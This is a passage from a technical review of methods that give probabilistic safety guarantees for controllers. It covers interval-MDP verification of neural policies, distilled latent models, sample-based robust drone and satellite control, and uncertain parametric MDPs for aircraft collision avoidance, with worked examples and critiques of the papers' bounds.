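If the network chooses its actions probabilistically, splitting a box of states doesn't produce smaller boxes in which it always takes the same action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore computes lower and upper bounds on each action's probability over a region, and uses these bounds in an interval MDP.

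A toy network shows how this works. A car follows another at a distance of d metres, and the network has one hidden neuron with the output h = max(0, d − 5). It gives acceleration the score 2h − 1 and braking the score h. The softmax function turns scores z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

For distances from 4 to 6 metres, h lies between 0 and 1, so the score for acceleration lies between −1 and 1 and the score for braking between 0 and 1. An action's probability rises with its own score and falls with the others. The upper bound for acceleration therefore combines its highest score with the lowest score for braking, which gives e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. The lower bound combines −1 with 1 and gives 0.12. (The formula printed in the paper uses one minus the other actions' lowest scores instead of the scores themselves, which appears to be a misprint.)

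| Distance | True probability of accelerating | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 m | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.73 |
| 4 to 5 m | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 to 5.5 m | 0.27 to 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| 5.5 to 6 m | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.62 |

The computed range is too wide because it combines scores that never occur together. The score for acceleration is 1 only at 6 metres, where the score for braking is also 1. Splitting the region reduces this error.

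In a real network, the highest and lowest scores can't be found by inspection. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the program represents it with linear inequalities and a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which case applies. Finding the highest score of an action over a region then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With three actions, the program solves six such problems per region to find the highest and lowest score of each action.

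In the resulting interval MDP, the model checker maximises the failure probability over which part of the region contains the true state and over the action probabilities within their ranges. This corresponds to PRISM's Pmaxmax query. Bacci and Parker prove that, for every state in the region, the result is at least the real probability of failure within the given number of steps.

### Splitting regions where they are too coarse

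The user sets a maximum spread, such as 0.33, and the program keeps splitting a region until no action's range is wider than that. To choose each cut, it queries the network at 1,000 random points in the region and looks for the boundary that best separates points where an action is likely from points where it is unlikely. It does not cut off extremely thin slices, because they would multiply the number of regions without much benefit.

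Sampling also saves time, because the program can split a region without solving any optimisation problem if the sampled probabilities already differ by more than the permitted spread. The samples could miss an extreme value, but the guarantee still holds because the program computes the final range of every region by optimisation.

Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons on three problems. In the first, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must not run into a car ahead that drives at a constant 28 m/s. In the third, the controller must keep a pendulum where it can still return to upright. To save time, the program can reuse an earlier region that fully contains a new one, at some cost in precision. The table shows selected results, with the larger of two starting regions for the ball:

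| Problem | Steps | Shape of regions | Maximum spread | Reuse | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
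| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The ball's controller is completely safe for 20 steps, but one choice of regions gives an upper bound of 0.63 on its risk. For the car, the upper bound for the same network ranges from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the regions. A high bound may therefore only mean that the regions are too coarse. The method gives no lower bound, so it can't show how much of the 0.031 is actual risk.

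More general shapes, with edges chosen to follow the network's decision boundaries, did not improve the bounds for the car. With reuse and a maximum spread of 0.33, they gave a bound of 0.47 instead of 0.078, probably because they grouped large areas that overlapped the unsafe states. Building the models took most of the running time. The horizons are typically the longest the program could check within three hours.

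### Abstraction error and ignorance of the environment

The ranges in this interval MDP, unlike those an engineer computes from recorded runs, arise only because a region contains many states with different action probabilities. In any single state, those probabilities are exact and the physics is known. The ranges therefore reflect abstraction error, which smaller regions would reduce but more data would not. The bound also holds with certainty instead of 99% confidence, but only for the assumed physics. If the real car accelerates more slowly than the equations predict, the bound may be wrong however small the regions are.

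To cover both kinds of uncertainty, the model must allow every combination of a state in the region and an environment consistent with the data. Suppose the network accelerates with a probability between 0.12 and 0.73 in some region, and the data show that acceleration causes a skid with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The probability of accelerating and skidding then ranges from 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 to 0.73 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11. Splitting the region narrows the first range, and collecting more data narrows the second. If the region were so small that the network accelerated with probability 0.5 throughout, the combined range would still be 0.025 to 0.075.

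The combined guarantee would hold at the confidence level of the range estimated from data, and that range must be correct in every state of the region. This is hard to ensure when states are continuous, because the car is practically never in the same state twice, so the engineer can't count outcomes state by state. She needs an assumption that relates outcomes in nearby states, for example that the physics is known apart from a disturbance whose distribution is the same everywhere.

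For the pendulum the extension would be easy. The engineer could test the motor, estimate a range for the fault probability, and use that range in place of 0.2. Neither of Bacci and Parker's papers does this.

### Learning a small model and a small policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, start without a model of the environment. They record the trained network's runs and use them to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a short code and reconstructs the state from it. The codes have 9 to 16 bits, so there are at most 65,536 of them. The method also learns the probabilities of moving from one code to another, and trains a simpler policy that sees only the code to imitate the original network. Training a simpler policy to imitate another is called distillation.

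The learned (latent) model is an ordinary finite MDP that a model checker can analyse. The program reserves some bits of each state's code for labels such as "unsafe" and copies them from the real state, so safe and unsafe states never share a code. This requires a known rule for recognising unsafe states.

The first version was difficult to train because, without special measures, the autoencoder tended to assign the same code to almost every state. It also predicted each bit of the next code separately, which can produce impossible combinations. Suppose a step leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to an unsafe state. A model that predicts the two labels independently assigns probability 1/4 to a state that is both goal and unsafe. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, fixed this by predicting the bits one after another, each based on the earlier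 ones. They also included the distance between the latent model and the real environment directly in the training objective. The new version distilled policies up to ten times faster.

### The bound on the distance from the real environment

For each state and action, the real environment and the latent model each give a probability distribution over the next code. The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of codes. The transition loss L is the average of this distance over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run.

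The loss limits how far the latent model's results can be from the truth. Imagine running the real system and the latent model side by side, with their random draws coordinated so that they agree as often as possible. They then separate at any given step with probability at most L on average. After they separate, one may fail and the other not, so their failure probabilities can differ by up to 1. With a discount factor γ, a separation at step t counts for γᵗ, and the total difference is at most

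γL + γ²L + γ³L + … = γL / (1 − γ).

The engineer can estimate an upper bound on L from a run of the distilled policy. At each step, she notes the probability that the latent model assigned to the code that came next and subtracts it from one, then averages the results over the run. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,400 steps are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence if the samples are independent. Consecutive steps are generally not independent, so she may need to sample steps that are far apart.

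This estimate can be much higher than the true loss. Suppose a fair coin decides between two codes and the latent model correctly gives each probability 1/2. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gives only probability 1/2 to whichever code occurs.

The 2023 experiments used standard control problems and a discount factor of 0.99. The fourth column below applies the formula to the measured losses:

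| Problem | Codes | Upper bound on L | Resulting bound on the difference | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds provide no information about the real failure probability. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 with this discount factor, the loss would have to be about 0.001. Even for LunarLander, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.88, which gives little weight to anything beyond the first ten or twenty steps. The 2021 paper describes losses between 0.2 and 0.6 as bounds on the difference in value, but its own theorem multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ).

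The discount also makes the failure probabilities look smaller than they are. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.13. If all of CartPole's failures occurred at that step, a discounted value of 0.032 would mean 24% of runs fail.

### What distillation leaves unverified

The guarantee applies only to the distilled policy, so an engineer who wants to rely on the guarantee has to deploy that policy instead of the original network. In the experiments, the distilled policy usually earned about as much reward as the original. The original may act differently in exactly the states where a mistake is dangerous.

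Even for the distilled policy, the bound is an average over the states the policy visits. A state that accounts for one step in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the loss, even if the latent model is completely wrong about it. The failure probabilities in the table are for the starting state, which can also be a small share of the visits. If an episode lasts 200 steps and always starts in the same state, that state may account for only 1/200 of the visits, so the error there could be 200 times the average.

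Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse corridor discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and treating such routes as uncertified until there is enough evidence.

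### Longer horizons and newer networks

The most mature tools for verifying neural policies check one decision at a time, according to the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues. Such a tool can prove, for instance, that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to drive forward, as long as sensor noise stays within given limits. The proof doesn't require a model of the environment, but it doesn't show whether the robot eventually hits something.

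In the survey's benchmarks, tools that pass approximate bounds through the network layer by layer scaled better than exact solvers. Bacci and Parker's method could use such bounds instead of the mixed-integer programs that took much of its running time on the pendulum. The resulting ranges might be wider, in which case the method would have to split more regions.

Progress in verifying whole runs is harder to measure because the field has no standard benchmarks for them. Marzari and colleagues identify the growth of the state space as the main obstacle and note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. Their open questions include whether guarantees should cover a set of possible environments and how to compute such guarantees efficiently.

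Transformers and recurrent networks add further difficulties. Transformers contain operations that the usual encoding of neurons as "zero or a weighted sum" can't represent exactly. Recurrent networks keep an internal memory, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. A verifier then has to group memory states as well as physical ones, and these groups may include memory states that no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms.

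## Flying a drone in turbulence of unknown distribution

A drone's designers usually know its equations of motion well, but they know much less about the wind it will meet. Control engineers often assume that disturbances follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which simplifies the computation but can badly underestimate the probability of strong gusts. Suppose the air is calm in 98% of time steps, and in the other 2% a gust pushes the drone 5 metres left or right with equal probability. The standard deviation of the push is 0.71 metres. Under a Gaussian distribution with this standard deviation, a push of more than 4 metres has a probability of less than one in 50 million, while the true probability is 2%.

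*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs only samples of the wind's effect. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) extended it and proved a guarantee for the whole model. Like the methods for neural networks, the method groups continuous states into regions, but it computes the controller from the equations and the samples instead of training one. The requirement is a reach-avoid objective, meaning the drone must reach a goal area, usually by a deadline, without entering an obstacle.

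### Regions and target points

For flight along a straight line, the papers use a model with position p, velocity v and an acceleration u between −4 and 4 that the controller chooses:

p′ = p + v + 0.5u + w₁

v′ = v + u + w₂

The terms w₁ and w₂ represent the wind's effect. The method applies to any linear system like this one, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, plus noise.

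The engineer divides the possible positions and velocities into regions, each of which becomes a state of an interval MDP. One extra state represents everything outside the mapped area and counts as failure. The goal and the obstacles must consist of whole regions.

Each action of the interval MDP has a target point, usually the centre of a region. To take the action, the drone uses the controls that would bring it exactly to the target if there were no wind. A single acceleration can't set both position and velocity, so the method plans two steps at a time. Without wind, two steps lead to position p + 2v + 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and velocity v + u₁ + u₂. To arrive at position 3 with velocity 2, the drone therefore needs

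u₁ = 2 − p − 1.5v and u₂ = p + 0.5v.

From rest at position 0, these are 2 and 0. From rest at position 0.5, they are 1.5 and 0.5.

An action is available in a region only if the drone can carry it out from every point there. Suppose a region contains all positions and velocities between −1 and 1. In the corner where both are −1, u₁ would have to be 4.5, above the limit of 4, so the action is unavailable in the whole region. If the velocities only range from −0.5 to 0.5, the required u₁ is at most 3.75 and the action is available. Smaller regions therefore make more actions available to the controller.

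The drone ends up at the target plus the wind's effect wherever in the region it starts, so the probabilities of reaching each next region are the same for every starting point. Grouping the states then adds no error that could build up over a flight. In Bacci and Parker's method, by contrast, the boxes come to include more and more states that can't occur. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, calls the first approach backward abstraction and Bacci and Parker's forward abstraction. The backward approach works even for requirements without a deadline, but the controls must be able to steer every part of the state. It also leaves out manoeuvres that don't aim at one of the target points, so the real drone might do better than the modelled one.

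### Turning wind samples into ranges

The engineer can get wind samples from a simulator or calculate them from recorded flights, by subtracting the state the equations predict from the state the drone reached. One set of N samples serves the whole model, whereas the robot at the junction needed separate attempts for every action in every state. The program adds each sample to an action's target point and counts how many of the resulting points lie in each region.

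Badings and colleagues turn the counts into ranges using the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation problems whose constraints are random samples. Shrinking a region around its centre until its edge touches the outermost sample inside it gives one shape, and stretching the region until its edge touches the nearest sample outside gives another. The theory bounds the probability that a new sample falls inside each shape. The original region lies between the two shapes, so its probability lies between theirs.

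The bounds depend only on the counts, so the program doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem. If k of the N samples land in the region, the lower bound is the hit probability p at which k or more hits would occur with probability β/(2N), where β is the permitted error rate for one range. The upper bound is the p at which k or fewer hits would occur with that same probability.

These are the equations of the Clopper–Pearson interval, with the error rate divided by N. The division comes from the proof, which covers all N possible counts at once. It is unnecessary here, because the engineer fixes the regions before drawing the samples, and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval is then already valid. The table compares the ranges for N = 3,200 and β = 0.01:

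| Samples in the region | Scenario approach | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.005 | 0 to 0.029 | 0 to 0.002 |

The lower bounds in the second row are slightly above zero, except for Hoeffding's. The second row matters more for the drone because the wind spreads each action's outcomes over about 20 regions on average, many of which have low probabilities.

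### The flight controller and its guarantee

PRISM then computes the robust policy. As in robust anytime learning, the program collects more samples, here doubling the number each time, until the worst-case probability of success is high enough. It also stops if even the best-case probability is below the required threshold, because more samples are then unlikely to help.

In flight, the controller finds the region that contains the drone's current state, looks up the policy's target point and computes the accelerations from the formulas above. This takes very little computing power.

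Badings and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability is a lower bound on the real drone's probability of success, with confidence of at least

1 − β · (number of actions) · (number of states).

The product is the largest possible number of different ranges, since a range depends on the target and the next region but not on where the drone starts. A regular grid has fewer, because a range there depends only on the offset between the target and the next region. For a satellite that must dock with another, there were about 6.4 million different ranges, and setting β to 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ gave an overall confidence of 95%. The worst-case probability of success was 0.56, and the satellite succeeded in 74% of simulations.

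The drone experiment used β = 0.01. With 25,515 actions, the summed error rates far exceed 1 even on a regular grid, so the theorem gives no overall confidence. By the general formula, 95% confidence would require a β of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. With 3,200 samples, that smaller β would make a range around 0.25 about 1.6 times as wide. The loop also uses the full error rate in every round, a weakness that Kueffner and colleagues found in robust anytime learning. The experiment allowed ten rounds, so dividing β by ten would fix this.

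The theorem assumes that the wind's effects are independent and come from one fixed distribution, both in the samples and in flight. Real gusts, however, can last several steps. Suppose the drone has three attempts to enter the goal area before the deadline, and the wind carries it past with probability 0.3 each time. All three attempts fail with probability 0.027 if the gusts are independent, but with probability 0.3 if the same wind blows throughout. The assumption also rules out wind that varies by location, such as on the sheltered side of a building. A distribution that changes with time is easier to handle if there is a deadline, because the engineer can collect separate samples for each step.

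### Results for the drone

The full drone model has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. The drone had to reach the goal within 64 steps, or 32 decisions, and the required probability of doing so was 0.75. The wind samples came from the Dryden gust model, a standard model of turbulence. The partition had 25,515 regions, which gave about 1.2 million pairs of a region and an available action.

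| Wind samples | Transitions in the interval MDP | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5 million | 80 s |
| 800 | 20.0 million | 194 s |
| 3,200 | 23.7 million | 327 s |
| 12,800 | 24.0 million | 776 s |

In strong turbulence, the worst-case probability reached 0.75 with 3,200 samples. In 10,000 simulated flights of each controller, the success rate was always above the computed bound. The controller took a short, narrow passage between the obstacles in weak turbulence and a longer, safer route around them in strong turbulence.

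For comparison, they built an ordinary MDP with the same regions and actions but used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. Its controllers succeeded much less often than the model predicted. Badings attributes this to small errors that add up over millions of transitions. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours actions whose risk happens to be underestimated. Suppose many actions each carry a 5% risk of a collision. With 25 samples per action, about 28% of the actions will show no collision, and the optimiser will favour these. A drone that takes such an action 32 times crashes with probability 81%, although the model predicts no risk.

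Neither paper tested a controller designed for Gaussian noise on the drone, so the experiment doesn't show how much that assumption would have cost. The researchers did compare their method with other tools on problems where the noise really was Gaussian. On a room-heating problem, the tool StocHy, which needs the exact noise distribution, gave similar guarantees but took 45 minutes to build its model, compared with about 7 seconds. On a spacecraft-docking problem, they compared it with a method from the toolbox SReachTools that optimises a fixed sequence of controls against sampled disturbances:

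| Noise variance | Method | Predicted success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Interval MDP, 25 samples | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Interval MDP, 1,600 samples | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Fixed sequence of controls | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Tenfold | Interval MDP, 25 samples | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Tenfold | Interval MDP, 1,600 samples | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Tenfold | Fixed sequence of controls | 0.40 | 0.19 |

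The fixed sequence can't react to the noise during the manoeuvre, which explains part of the difference in simulated success. Its two predictions are estimates without a confidence bound, and both were too high.

### Winds that the samples never contained

A gust that occurs once in 5,000 decisions is missing from a set of 3,200 samples about half the time. The range formula allows for this by giving a region with no samples a range from 0 to about 0.004, but both papers set the probability of reaching such a region to exactly 0. The theorem's proof requires every range to contain the true probability, so it doesn't strictly cover a model in which the wind can carry the drone to a region that no sample reached.

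The drone has about a 0.6% chance of meeting such a gust in 32 decisions, which matters little when the requirement is 0.75 but would matter a lot if it were 0.999. Keeping every empty region in the model would be correct, but the number of transitions would grow from 24 million to about 31 billion. It takes less computation to draw a second batch of samples and treat any landing outside the regions found by the first batch as a failure. If none of 3,200 new samples for a given action lands outside those regions, the probability of landing outside them is at most 0.0014, with 99% confidence.

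Such a correction doesn't help if the samples come from the wrong conditions. If the engineer recorded the wind only on calm days, the guarantee applies only to calm days. The simulated flights couldn't reveal this error, because their wind came from the same model as the samples. Badings and colleagues leave open how far the guarantee would still hold if the distribution changed by a limited amount.

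### The cost of more dimensions

State explosion limits the method to a few dimensions. The drone's 25,515 regions come from an average of only about five slices per dimension, and ten slices would give a million regions. A more realistic model of a quadcopter also includes three angles and three rates of rotation. Ten slices in each of all 12 dimensions would give a trillion regions.

The satellite problem also has six dimensions. With 158,125 regions and 20,000 samples, its interval MDP had 560 million transitions and exceeded the computer's 64 GB of memory. The researchers made it fit by working backwards from the deadline and merging regions. At the last decision, all that matters is whether the satellite reaches the goal, so the program can merge all regions outside the goal into a single state. At earlier decisions, it merges regions whose worst-case success probabilities lie in the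 same narrow band, such as 0.56 to 0.57, and gives them all the lowest value in the band. The result is still a valid lower bound, but the method works only for requirements with a deadline.

Badings describes another way to shrink the model. A simple feedback rule first stabilises the system, and the abstract policy can then add only small corrections. Fewer target points are therefore available from each region, so the model has fewer transitions.

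### What carries over to learned controllers

A trained network generally doesn't steer towards the same target from every point in a region, so the outcome probabilities vary within the region. A verifier would then have to use the forward approach, whose bounds loosen at every step.

An engineer could avoid this by training the network to choose a target point and leaving the accelerations to the formulas. Neither paper tries this. If the network's only input is the current region, it is an ordinary policy of the interval MDP, and a model checker can compute its worst-case value. If its input is the exact state, the model checker can consider every target the network might choose from any state in the region and use the worst one. The wind ranges stay the same in both cases because they don't depend on the policy.

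Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way as the ordinary MDP. An agent trained in a simulator that replays a few recorded gusts can learn to exploit the gaps in the record, as the optimiser did. Badings and colleagues note that training with randomised physics or an adversary has made learned controllers more robust in experiments, but rarely comes with formal guarantees.

### When the equations are uncertain too

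The drone's mass may also be uncertain, for instance because it carries different parcels. The group's follow-up paper, *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), allows such parameters to take any value in a given convex set, and the controller must achieve the required probability for every value in the set. Each wind sample then leads to a set of possible landing points instead of a single one. If this set lies only partly inside a region, the sample counts as a hit in the upper bound but not in the lower bound. The ranges therefore stay wide even with unlimited wind data, and only a better measurement of the mass can narrow them. The model also allows the drone to be heavy in one region and light in the next, which makes the bound pessimistic in the same way as for the drone that flies out and back in a steady wind.

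Later work drops the equations. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) gives an algorithm for building the finite model from data. *DARSY* (2026) describes a software tool for this task and notes that no general-purpose tool existed before. Such methods still need some assumption that relates nearby states. Bahmani and colleagues, for example, assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the outcome can change when the starting state changes. If the constant is 2, two starting points 0.5 apart lead to outcomes at most 1 apart under the same control and noise. The program must allow for every outcome within that distance, including transitions that never occurred in the data. Many probability ranges therefore start at zero, which causes the difficulties with unstable interval MDPs described earlier.

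## Aircraft collision avoidance with unknown parameters shared across the model

Researchers at Oxford have tested several methods for handling linked probabilities on a model of two aircraft flying towards each other. In the smallest version, the aircraft move on a 10 by 5 grid. At each step, each pilot flies straight, climbs or descends. One pilot is the agent, whose manoeuvres succeed with probability p, while the other pilot's succeed with probability q. The agent must reach the far end of the grid without a collision, however the other pilot manoeuvres.

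The model has 303 states and 3,468 transitions, but only two unknown parameters. Parker describes such parameters as navigation uncertainty and a pilot response factor. An interval MDP gives every transition its own range, which allows the agent's aircraft to respond well in one square and badly in the next, even though p is the same everywhere in the model.

### Two risks that cannot both be high

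Suppose the other pilot climbs with probability θ and otherwise descends, and the agent meets this pilot twice. In the first encounter the agent has to climb, so the aircraft collide with probability θ. In the second it has to descend, so they collide with probability 1 − θ. Records of similar encounters give a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for each of the two risks. (The formulas and ranges come from a proof by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*.)

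The first range for θ is 0.4 to 0.7 and the second is 0.3 to 0.6, so only values from 0.4 to 0.6 are in both.

| What nature may choose | Worst pair of risks | Chance of surviving both encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Each risk separately, from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Each risk separately, from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| A single θ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

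No pilot could produce the worst case in the first row, because the two risks must add up to one. Using this constraint only to narrow the ranges raises the guarantee from 0.09 to 0.16. Requiring the same θ in both encounters raises it to 0.24.

### Uncertain parametric MDPs

A parametric MDP has formulas such as θ and 1 − θ in place of some transition probabilities. Choosing values for the parameters gives an ordinary MDP. An uncertain parametric MDP also has a probability distribution over the parameter values, and the engineer usually doesn't know this distribution. Each new environment, such as a day with its own weather and traffic, has parameter values drawn from the distribution, and these stay fixed for the whole run. In the experiments with the small aircraft model, the parameter p averages 0.83 and q averages 0.17.

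An agent that knows the parameters before it chooses a policy can do much better than one that doesn't. Suppose θ is either 0 or 1, so the other pilot always descends or always climbs, and the agent is free to do either. If the agent knows θ, it can always avoid a collision. If it doesn't, always climbing or always descending fails in one of the two environments, and tossing a coin succeeds with probability 1/2 in both.

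Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, note that an earlier method needs the parameter values at run time to apply a policy. It guarantees that most environments have a good policy, but an agent that can't observe the parameters can't tell which one to use. They therefore look for a single policy that performs as well as possible in the worst of a set of sampled environments.

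One way to find it is to treat the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks a sampled environment. This becomes impractical for large models, since one with 303 states and three actions in each has more than 10¹⁴⁴ policies even without memory or randomness. Rickard and colleagues therefore use a gradient method that adjusts the action probabilities directly. They also avoid policies with unlimited memory, which can do best on the sampled environments but may overfit them and do worse in new ones.

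### From sampled environments to a promise about new ones

Rickard and colleagues assume that the engineer knows every transition probability in the sampled environments. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* drops this assumption. The method has five steps:

1. Sample a number of environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Compute one policy from the training set.
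3. Record runs in each verification environment and use them to learn an interval MDP that contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − γ.
4. Compute the policy's worst-case value in each of these interval MDPs, and promise the lowest of these values.
5. Bound the risk that the policy does worse than promised in a new environment from the same distribution.

The risk in step 5 is a share of environments, weighted by how likely they are. If the guaranteed success probability is 0.59 and the risk is 2%, the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.59 in 98% of environments.

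To derive the bound, suppose first that the engineer knew the policy's exact success probability in each of N verification environments and promised the lowest of these. The risk that the policy does worse than this in a new environment can exceed ε only if all N samples missed the worst ε of environments, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 300 environments and a 1% chance of error allowed, this gives ε = 1.5%. The drone's designers applied the same method, the scenario approach, to samples of wind.

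The second layer of uncertainty is that each interval MDP may fail to contain its environment, in which case the computed value may be too high. With γ = 0.0001, all 300 models are valid with a probability of only about 97%, which is not enough for 99% confidence overall. The theorem therefore allows for up to m invalid models. For any policy fixed before the engineer looks at the verification set, the risk is at most ε with confidence 1 − η, where ε solves

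Pr[Bin(N, γ) ≤ m] − (1 − η) = Pr[Bin(N, ε) ≤ m].

Bin(N, x) is the number of successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability x. The left-hand side is the part of the error rate η that remains after allowing for more than m invalid models. The right-hand side is the chance that at most m of the N samples come from the worst ε of environments. The engineer doesn't need to know which models are invalid, because the lowest of all N values can't exceed the lowest of the valid ones.

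She may choose whichever m gives the smallest ε. For N = 300, γ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the equation has no solution for m = 0, and gives 2.2% for m = 1 and 2.8% for m = 2. The paper reports 2.7%, which apparently corresponds to m = 2, so its bound is slightly looser than necessary. Reducing γ to one in a million would lower the risk bound more, to 1.5%, and widen the ranges by only about a quarter.

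The theorem covers any policy, including a neural network, as long as the engineer can compute a lower bound on its value in each environment. The size of the model doesn't affect ε. However, the bound applies to a single policy, so if she compares several policies on the same verification set and keeps the best, she has to divide η among them. She wouldn't have to do this with an interval MDP learned for one fixed environment.

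### Results in unseen environments

The experiments used 300 environments for training and 300 for verification, with up to a million runs in each. The researchers then measured the risk on 1,000 new environments:

| Problem | Value in the worst verification environment | Promised value | Bound on the risk | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability of success | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
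| Drone, probability of success | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Rover, probability of success | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game, expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Chain, expected steps (fewer is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The guarantees are close to the true values because a million runs per environment leave very narrow ranges. The aircraft case used up to 600 million simulated encounters, far more than anyone could record in real flights. The measured risks are well below the bound because the bound has to hold for 99% of possible samples, while the average chance that a new environment is worse than all 300 earlier ones is 1 in 301, or 0.33%.

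An engineer can guarantee better performance by leaving out the worst verification environments, if she decides in advance how many to leave out. For the aircraft, leaving out five raised the bound on the risk to 5.2% and the measured risk to 1.7%. Leaving out ten raised them to 7.5% and 4.6%.

The paper computes its ranges with the Wilson score interval, which uses a normal approximation and can be too narrow for rare events. For example, an outcome with a probability of 0.000015 has about a 1.5% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 samples. If it occurs once, the computed range starts just above the true probability, so the range excludes the true value far more often than the intended 0.01%. This probably made little difference in the experiments, where most probabilities were not that small, but a strict guarantee would need Clopper–Pearson intervals.

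The researchers trained policies in two ways. The first merges the ranges from all training environments into a single interval MDP and solves it. The second, robust meta reinforcement learning, directly improves the policy's performance in the worst training environment. On the aircraft problem, the two methods had similar results, at 0.595 and 0.588. On the chain, the first method needed 485 steps in the worst environment and the second needed 127.

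The chain's two actions move the agent forward with probabilities p and 1 − p, and any failure sends it back to the start. Merging the ranges ignores the fact that both probabilities depend on the same p, so both actions look bad in the worst case. A policy that picks either action with equal probability moves forward with probability 1/2 whatever p is, and needs 126 steps on average to make six forward moves in a row. Reinforcement learning came very close to that figure. But on the rover, its success probability was only 0.0002, compared with 0.785 for the merged ranges. The guarantee correctly reflected this failure, since it doesn't depend on how well training went.

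*Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) uses a similar sampling method to study where in the model failures arise, which the risk bound doesn't show. The method looks for sets of states that make an undesired outcome more likely whichever actions the agent takes, and bounds the probability that a given set still has this effect when the parameters change. In a path-planning example, it found the waypoints that substantially influenced the undesired outcomes.

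### Projecting sampling error onto the parameters

If the environment is fixed and the engineer knows the formulas but not the parameter values, she can learn more from the same data by using the links between transitions. Schnitzer and colleagues compute a range for each distinct formula, pooling the data from all transitions that share it. They then keep only the parameter values that put every formula within its range, as in the example with two encounters. The remaining values include the true ones if all the ranges are correct, which has a probability of at least 99.9% in their experiments.

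A range for one formula can therefore narrow the range for another, even if the second formula describes a transition that never occurs in the data. In their rover example, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two channels and v₁ and v₂ are known numbers that depend on the rover's position. The messages sent from each position limit the possible values of θ₁ and θ₂, and these limits also apply at positions the rover has never visited.

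Finding the best policy for the exact region is NP-hard in general, because nature must use the same parameter values everywhere. The researchers therefore tested three ways of giving nature more freedom:

- Nature may pick different parameter values from the region for each state and action. Value iteration then has to solve a small linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for every state and action in every round.
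- Each formula gets the range of values it can take over the region. This produces an ordinary interval MDP, which the greedy procedure can solve quickly.
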